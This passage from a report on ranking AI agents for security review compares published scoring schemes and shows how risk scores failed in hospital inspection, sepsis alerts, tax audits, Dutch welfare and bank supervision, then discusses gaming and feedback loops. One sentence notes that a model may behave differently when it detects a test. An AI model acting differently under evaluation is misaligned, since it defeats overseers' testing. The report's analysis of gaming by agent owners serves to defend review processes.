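*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) combines the factors in a weighted average. A language model, with help from people where it is uncertain, scores a planned action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. The software converts the weighted average to a scale of 0 to 100. In the paper's sample settings, it automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies mitigations to those between 30 and 60, and refers those at 60 or above to a person. The paper's one worked case, an agent that signs up for websites, scores 58,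 so the agent must confirm the email address and verify the user before it submits a form.

Averaging can hide the kind of danger that Liu and colleagues worry about. Suppose an action scores 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 on eleven other dimensions of equal weight. The average is 17.5 out of 100, so the sample settings approve the action. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, and would give this action a concentration score of about 50 out of 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend checking the outliers in such cases. However, the sample cut-offs use only the average, so the concentration score won't affect the decision unless someone changes the settings to include it.

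Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks that relies mainly on a product. Impact (*I*) runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy (*A*) from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for actions that nobody can reverse. The tool total (*T*) stops at 20:

risk = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The cap limits how much a large number of tools can raise an agent's score. One of the 17 invented agents in the simulation searches logs and documents using 60 read-only tools. Simply adding the tool points to *I* × *A* would have given it a score of 32 and put it eighth, ahead of agents that value collateral and raise alerts when a trading limit is breached. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest of three tiers.

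Multiplying the ratings creates a different weakness. An agent whose every action needs approval has an autonomy rating of 1, so it can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14. The middle tier starts at 15.2, so the agent always stays in the lowest tier, even if it trades with the bank's own money. That placement is reasonable only if the person approving the trades reads them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also record which agents use one another's output. When their simulated trading agent fails a test, the system blocks the six agents that depend on it directly or indirectly, while the other ten keep running. Such a record would help with triage under any scoring rule, because reviewers could use it to find the agents whose review would protect several others.

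Khoo and colleagues use cut-offs in their Agentic Risk and Capability framework (also abbreviated ARC). Developers identify what an agent can do, look up the associated risks, and rate the impact and likelihood of each from 1 to 5. Risks that reach the organisation's minimum for both need specific controls. A hypothetical research agent has 38 possible risks, 10 of which meet cut-offs of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A coding agent has 48, of which 25 meet them.

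The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Khoo and colleagues gave the coding agent's company a lower cut-off for likelihood. Requiring a minimum for each rating can also exclude the wrong risk. The research agent's cut-offs exclude a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, but include one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The framework is mainly meant for choosing controls, so an organisation that ranked agents by how many risks met the cut-offs would be using it for a different purpose.

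### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and impact ratings. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found faults that also affect schemes for scoring agents.

One fault of risk matrices is poor resolution. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give the same rating to very different risks. The AIVSS bands have a similar problem, although AIVSS isn't a matrix. Of the 45 pairs that the ten examples form, the CVSS bands separate 36 and the AIVSS bands only 21, so adding information about the agents gives a team a less complete ranking.

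Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a medium probability starts at 10% and a medium harm at $100,000. An agent with a 12% chance of causing $120,000 of harm is medium on both. Another with a 9% chance of causing $900,000 of harm is low on probability and medium on harm, so it gets a lower priority. Its expected harm is $81,000, compared with $14,400 for the first.

Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than a random order when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and add up to 0.8 for every agent. Agents that are low on both have frequencies between 0.3 and 0.5, so their risk (frequency times severity) is between 0.15 and 0.16. Agents that are high on one have less than 0.3 on the other, so their risk is below 0.15. The matrix gives the second group higher priority, although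 every agent in it is less risky than every agent in the first. A random order would get about half of the comparisons between the two groups right.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that this kind of negative correlation is quite common. It is plausible for agents too, because sensible organisations give the most freedom to the agents that can do the least damage. In Anthropic's data on tool calls, agents sending meeting reminders had high autonomy and low risk, while those retrieving patients' records had low autonomy and high risk. The correlation across a real fleet is probably much weaker than in the example, and the same matrix would work well if frequency and severity rose together. An organisation should therefore check how the two are related in its own fleet before it relies on a matrix.

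Cox also argues that risk categories can't show how to divide a budget among countermeasures. A rating leaves out *r*, the chance that a review fixes the problem, and *c*, the hours the review takes. Those two factors put the helpdesk agent ahead of a much riskier purchasing agent in the first section. Cox also notes that people can give opposite ratings to the same risk because they have to interpret the bands. Liu and colleagues list this kind of subjectivity among their own scheme's main limitations.

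Data on harm from agents is very scarce. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people often recommend matrices in such cases, but sorting risks into bands doesn't remove the uncertainty. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that bands can hide important differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A reviewer who believes an agent has a 1% to 5% chance of causing $1 million to $3 million of harm can write down those ranges instead. The figures are still guesses, but they keep a $3 million risk distinct from a $300,000 one, and someone can later compare them with what happened.

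### How official regimes sort systems

Official regimes give an organisation little help with ranking its own agents. The EU's AI Act sorts systems, largely by use, into four tiers, which Satta Chiris and Mishra list as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because of how hiring decisions affect people, but the same agent would be in a lower tier if it sorted invoices.

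Liu and colleagues criticise the Act for not accounting for agents, since it predates their spread. Sorting by use still catches an agent that does a high-risk job. The larger problem for triage is that the tiers reflect danger to people's safety and rights, so many agents that could badly damage a company fall outside the high tier. Probably none of the six agents in our fleet would be in it, not even the one that can delete the company's servers.

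Singapore's official framework for agents, first published in January 2026, is voluntary and separate from Khoo and colleagues' proposal. It describes factors that affect the impact and likelihood of harm and leaves organisations to weigh them.

US banks have long had to sort their models by importance under the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. According to Liu and colleagues, the current guidance, SR 26-2, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, but they still cite it as a reason to rate any customer-facing payment agent at least Medium. A bank may sensibly borrow the guidance's approach, but the guidance doesn't specify which tier an agent belongs in.

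### Whether any scheme has been tested against harm

None of these schemes comes with evidence that the agents or flaws it rates highest go on to cause more harm. OWASP's ten examples are invented scenarios, and OWASP still has to calibrate its mitigation factor with data from users. Liu and colleagues describe their seven profiles as illustrative. Satta Chiris and Mishra write that the field lacks empirically validated tools for governing agents, but they test AURA on a single sample case. Khoo and colleagues leave validating their risks and controls to future work.

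Narayanan and Nagaraj test their scheme's behavior most thoroughly. They publish code that reproduces their simulation, and prove that a failure blocks every agent that depends on the failed one and no others. The proof shows that the software works as designed, but it can't show that the impact ratings are right, because they invented the 17 agents and recorded no losses. The AgentRiskBOM score for open-source agents has the same limitation.

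Martinuz and Ceravolo could compare EPSS with CVSS by counting how many of the flaws CISA later listed were caught by each. Nobody can yet do this for two ways of ranking agents, so for now an organisation that chooses between a sum, a product and a tree is choosing between assumptions about how agents fail. It can at least run several rules on its own register and look closely at the agents whose rank changes most from one rule to another, since their ranks depend most on those assumptions.

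## Risk scores that failed in inspection, tax, welfare and medicine

In several other fields, researchers have compared risk scores with what happened later. Some scores barely predicted anything, some predicted the wrong thing, and some worked at first but failed as the organisation they described grew.

### A hospital score that predicted almost nothing

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England, with about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a tool meant to help it decide which hospitals to inspect. It rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and the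 trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the maximum possible total.

Suppose 12 of a trust's 150 indicators score 1 and four score 2. The total is 20 out of a possible 300, or 6.7%. The highest of the six risk bands started at 7%, so one more indicator at elevated risk would put the trust in that band, whether the indicator was about deaths or flu jabs.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections, in which large specialist teams visited a trust and rated its care. The CQC had promised to inspect every trust at least once, so its teams also visited trusts with low scores. This makes the comparison a better test than most, because regulators usually learn little about places they choose not to visit.

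| Risk bands | Good or Outstanding | Requires improvement or Inadequate | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (higher risk) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| 4 to 6 (lower risk) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts in the higher-risk bands were slightly less likely than the others to be performing poorly. The 50 higher-risk trusts included 39 poor performers, while a random 50 would have contained about 40. Griffiths and colleagues report the result as an accuracy of 47.6%, but accuracy is a bad measure for triage, because calling every trust high risk would have been 80% accurate without helping anyone choose where to go first.

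The tool did somewhat better with the worst trusts. The top band held 27 trusts, including 6 of the 13 that inspectors rated Inadequate, and a random 27 would have included three or four. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool can't be used to set priorities. That seems a little strong, since a regulator with time for only 27 inspections would rather find six failing trusts than three or four. But this was the best result from several cut-offs, and with only 13 Inadequate trusts it could easily be luck.

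Weighting all the indicators equally may have masked the useful ones, but different weights alone might not have helped much. The CQC's previous tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators, and *Wisdom of patients*, a later study of the same inspection regime, notes that critics attacked the tool for poor and late data as well as for its complexity. Griffiths and colleagues also suggest that figures for a whole trust can hide one bad department, or that inspectors and statistics measure different things.

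The ten agent factors in AIVSS and the totals in TrustX have the same equal weights, so a rating that predicts nothing counts as much as one that predicts a lot. An agent is much smaller than a hospital trust, which leaves less room for a good average to hide a bad part. But the CQC's indicators included deaths and complaints, whereas agent scores mostly describe how the agent is set up. It would be surprising if untested agent scores predicted harm better than the CQC's indicators did.

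### Missed sepsis and false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

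The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5. (The developers of EPSS use a different measure, based on precision and recall.) *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review that summarises the study, reports coverage of 33% and efficiency of 12% at the alert setting tested.

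In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would flag about 190 stays. It would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise nearly 170 false alarms. Picking 190 stays at random would catch about 13 cases.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model could be good at predicting which patients will be billed for sepsis and still be of little use to a nurse. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, and doctors usually prescribe those once they already suspect an infection. EPSS has a similar weakness when its scores rise only after attacks are widely known.

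Epic released a much better, redesigned model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model using its own past patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, efficiency roughly doubled, from 7–14% to 13–26%.

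| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% | Efficiency | Efficiency compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 3 times |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4 times |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 7 times |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 11 times |

Oregon has the highest efficiency mainly because sepsis is most common there. The model is best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, where sepsis is rarest. The cut-offs differ widely between sites, so if Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

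Even Michigan's 60% leaves out people who developed sepsis before the model could score them. The study excluded them because the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. They were 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers coverage there to 42%. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived.

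Staff would still have to deal with many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. They could silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

An organisation that adopts a published cut-off for agents, such as the sample settings of 30 and 60 in AURA, would make the same mistake as a hospital that copies another hospital's cut-off. It also may not be able to work out its own, because few organisations will have even a hundred serious agent incidents to learn from, whereas the four health systems had 7,401 cases of sepsis. False alarms are also a bigger burden when each one takes two days of review, although reviewers who find no serious fault may still remove some permissions that the agent didn't need.

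### A tax score aimed at the wrong target

A score can predict its target accurately and still select the wrong cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one individual tax return in 200. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method on taxpayers whose race appeared in other government records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

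Much of the gap was among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group, so greater underreporting doesn't explain the difference.

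Much of the explanation is what the IRS chose to predict. Its main audit programme for these claimants targets overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Two hypothetical claimants show the difference.

| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the return | Claims a child who doesn't qualify | Leaves out most of a business's income |
| Overclaimed credit | $3,000 | $1,000 |
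| Other unpaid tax | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total owed | $3,000 | $9,000 |

A score for overclaimed credits can rank taxpayers differently from a score for total unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on claiming children, while the people who underreported most, typically by hiding business income, were disproportionately not Black. They simulated different audit rules using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. In these simulations, the IRS would have audited Black claimants less often than others if it had targeted total unpaid tax.

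One practical argument for the narrower target is that the IRS can often settle a question about a child by post, whereas hidden business income takes a longer audit by someone with more training. Elzayn and colleagues found that changing the target would uncover more unpaid tax but each audit would cost more. Judged by money recovered per hour, A should still come first if A's audit takes less than a third as long as B's. That calculation leaves out the burden on the family, whose refund the IRS usually holds until the audit is over.

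The disparity had causes besides the target. It was larger than differences in overclaiming would explain, and Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the available data, such as child custody records, predict errors less well for some groups than for others. A target can also be too crude. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS's selection model historically predicted whether a taxpayer had misreported, so it treated a $100 error like a $100,000 one.

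A score that predicts whether a review of an agent will find something could go wrong in the same way. It would favour deployments with small faults that are easy to prove, such as an out-of-date owner or an unused permission, over an agent with a subtle flaw in how it handles payments. The tax authority can naturally measure its target in money, but an organisation that wants to predict total harm from agents has to decide how many dollars a leaked customer file is worth. It may well count findings instead because that is easier.

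### Proxies in Dutch welfare scores

In the Netherlands, an algorithm played a leading part in a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, recalls that case and describes another in Rotterdam. The city's algorithm ranked people on welfare partly by easily observed proxies for risk, such as their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* adds that the scores took in people's mental health history and relationships.

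Speaking poor Dutch may correlate with recorded fraud without being fraud itself, if investigators have looked hardest at people who speak poor Dutch or if such people make more honest mistakes on the forms. A model trained on those records can't distinguish between these explanations.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that predicted whether a welfare application deserved investigation. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 inputs, none of them nationality or gender. It also tested the model for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who were sharply critical. The figures below describe the first version and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

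| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the last row and against everyone else in the other three. No adjustment could equalise all four rows, because the share of applications that deserved investigation differed between the groups. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same share of mistaken investigations. It changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and most of the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared.

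Then the city tried the model on live applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this could be chance, because the trial was short. The model's main purpose was to help the city investigate fewer people and find more problems among them, but investigations went up and the share that found something hardly changed. The city shelved the pilot that November and later dropped the whole project.

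The extra investigations arose because the model was trained on past cases that caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in normal operation. The model therefore overestimated how many people needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have fixed this, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

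The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still describes the model as able to judge which applications to investigate better than staff can, a claim the pilot didn't support. Anyone choosing an agent risk score from a supplier's description should check whether the description was written before or after the score's trial.

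An agent score could pick up proxies from old reviews in much the same way. If reviewers have mostly examined agents built by non-programmers, a model trained on their findings may learn that non-programmers build dangerous agents, while engineers' agents keep running with broad credentials. The danger is smaller if the score uses an agent's access directly, because permission to delete a database is part of how the harm would happen, whereas an applicant's ability to speak Dutch plays no part in fraud. Wrongly reviewing an agent is also much less cruel than wrongly sending investigators to someone's home.

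### A bank that outgrew its supervision

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own role that year. It sorts banks by size and supervises those above a threshold much more intensively. In July 2018 it raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $50 billion at the start of 2018, and the change delayed its move to heavier supervision by at least three years.

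The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives figures showing that examiners spent less time on the bank while it was growing very fast. A risk model called BETR recommended how many hours they should spend on each bank and each type of risk.

| Year | Bank's assets | Hours the model recommended | Hours examiners spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | 4,870 | 7,919 |
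| 2020 | Over $100 billion | 3,920 | 6,872 |
| 2022 | $217 billion in March | Not applicable (large-bank team) | 24,719 |

The model recommended only 50 hours a year, about 1% of the total, for liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out when customers want their money. Liquidity was the risk that brought the bank down. For credit, the model recommended 3,920 hours in 2019 and 2,880 in 2020. One official told the inspector general that the model's developers had built it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on larger ones. Examiners exceeded the recommended hours by well over half, but some thought they had to accept them, and one called them "a detrimental handcuff".

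The Federal Reserve misjudged Silicon Valley Bank in a second ranking. When the pandemic stopped on-site examinations in 2020, it sorted its work by priority. It put the bank in the low-risk group because the bank's customers were technology companies and their investors, not hotels and restaurants, and cancelled five examinations. The later run on the bank was so fast because its customers were concentrated in the technology sector.

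The bank crossed the $100 billion threshold in February 2021. Staff described a "cliff effect", because the rules and the team changed abruptly and nobody had prepared for it. Supervision hadn't become stricter as the bank grew towards the threshold, because senior officials worried that supervisors might apply the large-bank rules early. The new team saw serious weaknesses by that autumn, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months before. Partly for that reason, the new team didn't lower the bank's rating until August 2022.

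The threshold only partly explains the failure. Supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the bank in 2022 as in 2019 and found many problems, but its liquidity rating was still satisfactory on the day it failed. In terms of the harm-averted formula, hours rose while *r*, the chance that a review fixes the cause, stayed low.

An organisation would create the same cliff if it gave full reviews only to agents with more than, say, 1,000 users. An agent that went from 50 users to 900 in a month would get no more attention than one that had stayed at 50. Speed of growth should count as well as size, and the review should start before the agent reaches the threshold. An organisation can also stop an agent from adding its 1,001st user until someone has reviewed it, whereas a regulator can hardly tell a bank to stop taking deposits for a fortnight while the regulator assembles a team.

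### When the riskiest place is a good place to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Inspecting the most dangerous workplaces may not prevent the most injuries, because some of them might stay just as dangerous afterwards.

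Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, measured the effect of inspections under an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces. The programme chose some of these workplaces at random for inspection, which allowed a fair comparison with similar ones that inspectors didn't visit. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9% from the about 27 expected without one.

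They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen differently. Sending inspectors where they would avert the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices did. Sending them where the most injuries were likely would have done nearly as well. OSHA didn't try either rule, so these are estimates from past data. But they rest on random assignment, which makes them stronger evidence than anything available for agent scores. They show that with better prediction, the same number of inspections can prevent many more injuries.

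The result also weakens the earlier argument against ranking agents by risk alone. Risk is a good guide when reviews are about equally effective everywhere, and OSHA's inspections seem to have been close enough to that. A team that knows little about which reviews are likely to succeed can reasonably start with the riskiest agents by default.

Agents probably differ from one another in more ways than workplaces do. The purchasing and helpdesk agents from the first section, for instance, differed greatly in both review time and the chance of a fix. A team can correct for review time fairly easily by estimating it from earlier reviews of similar agents, but the chance of a fix is harder to estimate. Johnson and colleagues had injury counts for both inspected and uninspected workplaces, but an organisation with 1,000 agents and only three serious incidents a year would have to rely on its reviewers'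 judgement.

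## Gaming, feedback and checks against outcomes

A score that ranks agents well at first can get worse with use. Teams learn which answers keep their agents out of the review queue, while reviewers get information mostly about high-scoring agents. An organisation may not notice either problem, because it rarely finds out what was wrong with the agents it didn't review.

### How profiling can do worse than chance

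In 1999 US airports began using the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared passengers' ticket records with a secret profile and flagged some people for a closer search. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that terrorists could beat this system more easily than a purely random one. Their argument needs five premises:

- The airport has enough staff to search only a fixed share of passengers closely, say 8%.
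- Passengers can tell whether the system has flagged them, because someone questions them or unpacks their bags.
- A person's score stays much the same from one trip to the next.
- A practice trip is safe, because the police have no reason to arrest someone who isn't carrying a weapon.
- The group has enough patience, and enough variety among its members, to find someone the profile misses.

The group sends members on harmless flights until one of them has passed several times without a closer search, and then gives that person the weapon. Suppose the airport flags 6% of passengers by profile and another 2% at random. The attacker now has only a 2% chance of a closer search, compared with 8% if the airport had chosen everyone at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a closer search catches an attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time, which gives these chances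 of an arrest:

random selection only: 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

profiling, after many practice trips: 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

The real scores were secret, so the simulated attacks used several invented score distributions. Profiling did worse than random selection once the attacking group required four practice trips without a flag, even when the profile was quite accurate.

The loss against careful attackers is small, though, because it is only the benefit of the random searches that profiling replaced. Profiling can gain a lot against careless attackers. On the same figures, a profile that flagged 60% of attackers who hadn't practised would lead to the arrest of 56% of them, almost twice as many as random selection.

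Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, doubt the last premise. Real groups are finite, and if intelligence services can connect the members, a flag on one makes flags on the others more likely. They also point out that practice runs can deter attackers. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being flagged, succeeds 15% of the time if flagged and 80% if not, and will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without practice, his overall chance of success is 41%, so he attacks. With practice, he gives up if he is flagged, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 32%. That benefit disappears if he belongs to a group that can send an unflagged member in his place.

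A flag is also useless unless the closer search is better than the ordinary one. If *C* is the chance that the profile flags an attacker, and few passengers are flagged at random, Martonosi and Barnett's model reduces to:

chance of stopping an attacker ≈ ordinary detection + *C* × (closer detection − ordinary detection)

In the example, this is 20% + 60% × (85% − 20%), or 59%. Raising *C* by five points would add about three points to the total, while a better scanner that raised both detection rates by five points would add five. For agents, the equivalent of a better scanner is a control on every deployment, such as credentials that expire.

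### Teams that manage their own scores

Several of these premises hold more easily inside an organisation than at an airport. An agent's owner often fills in the risk form, sees the score, and can change the answers and resubmit at no risk. The motive is much milder, since most owners only want to launch on time, and some will understate an agent's access because they don't know how much it has. But understated answers move a dangerous agent down the review queue whatever the owner's reason.

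The easiest way to lower a score is to overstate the mitigations. Under AIVSS, rating them as strong was enough to lower the water agent's flaw from Critical to Medium. An organisation can make this harder by giving credit only for controls that someone outside the team has tested. It can also take permissions and approval settings directly from the systems that enforce them instead of asking the owner.

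A team can also split one agent into several. Suppose an organisation rates each agent's access, autonomy and exposure from 1 to 5, multiplies the ratings, and reviews every agent that scores 50 or more.

| Agent | Access | Autonomy | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent: reads suppliers' emails and pays them | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| After the split: inbox agent, which reads the emails and writes payment requests | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
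| After the split: payment agent, which carries out the requests | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Neither of the new agents gets a review, but a fake invoice can still lead to a payment through the inbox agent's request. Taking the highest rating on each factor across all the connected agents helps, because it brings the score back to 100. Giving the pair its riskier member's score doesn't, because both agents score 20.

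Splitting an agent can also be good design. The pair is safer than the original agent if the inbox agent can pass on only an invoice number and the payment agent checks that number against approved orders. A team that wants the lower score should have to show reviewers that kind of limit.

Chakrabarti and Strauss recommend hiding from passengers whether the system has flagged them. Hiding an agent's score is less attractive, because an owner who doesn't know why an agent scored high can't fix it. Random checks avoid that problem but are a weak deterrent on their own. If reviewers check 5% of low-scoring agents each year, a false answer will last 20 years on average.

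A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a clean result from adversarial testing can understate the risk in normal use.

### Findings only where reviewers look

Even if everyone answers honestly, an organisation that reviews only high-scoring agents can't tell how good its score is, because the score determines which outcomes it observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return.

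Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents and reviews the 100 with the highest scores. It finds serious faults in 20. Those results fit both of these cases:

| | Useful score | Useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents among the 100 reviewed | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty agents among the other 900 | 18 | 180 |
| Coverage | 53% | 10% |
| Faulty agents that 100 random reviews would find | About 4 | 20 |

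The organisation sees only the first row, so every fault on record belongs to a high-scoring agent. In the second case, choosing agents at random would have worked just as well, even though the record makes the score look successful.

*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one team reviewed 40% of its agents and another reviewed 10%. The organisation could use the score to pick a quarter of the agents the first team reviewed, which is 10% of that team's total, and compare the findings with the second team's. The picked agents have all been reviewed, so their outcomes are known. The comparison is fair only if the two teams have similar agents, and few organisations will have two such teams.

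Researchers are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods that their developers demonstrated in a criminal justice setting. No method can recover much information about a kind of agent that nobody has reviewed.

### How the error can grow

The problem gets worse if the organisation uses its findings to update the score. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. Any crime the officer discovers there adds to that area's record and makes another visit more likely.

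If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this, and the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and luck. With one past incident in each area, every split is equally likely, from nearly all visits in one area to nearly all in the other. If the rates are instead 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with 11%.

The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose 11% of sales agents and 10% of finance agents have faults, and an organisation splits its reviews equally between the two groups in the first month, then in proportion to the faults found in each group the month before. On average, sales agents get 52% of the reviews in the second month, about 91% after two years and 99.7% after five years.

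This does no harm until conditions change. Ensign and colleagues want visits to match each area's share of crime, but a review team mainly wants to find faults, and 100 reviews of sales agents find slightly more faults than an even split would. But if a model upgrade doubled the fault rate among finance agents in the sixth year, the team could easily miss the change because it would be reviewing hardly any of them.

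Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discount findings from places that get many visits. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area, the force should ignore 90% of the incidents the officer discovers there, and 10% of those in the other area. A review team can get much the same effect by comparing findings per review instead of total findings. In the example, the rates would be 11% and 10%, so the team would see that the two kinds of agent are nearly equal. However, the rate for finance agents becomes unreliable as they get fewer reviews.

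Incidents that users report are useful here because they don't depend on where reviewers look. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, the correct share of police visits to the area with more crime was 56.7%. When only crimes that officers discovered were counted, the share rose to 100%. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error but didn't remove it, even under the generous assumption that people report crime at its true rate. Reports about agents will probably be more uneven, because a customer notices a wrong refund sooner than anyone notices an internal agent copying files it shouldn't.

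### Incident counts without a denominator

Agents have nothing like the shared identifiers and attack records that made it possible to test EPSS. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies heavily on press reports, so it misses failures that stay inside a company. OWASP also publishes round-ups of major incidents. The one for 1 January to 11 April 2026 covered eight, according to the website Claw Times.

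Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and a California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. If an ordinary internal agent deleted its owner's files, probably neither law would require a report.

OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models is the largest attempt so far to use incidents to set priorities for AI security. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Project leader Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the team had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that software had found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The expert vote counts for three-quarters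 of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary.

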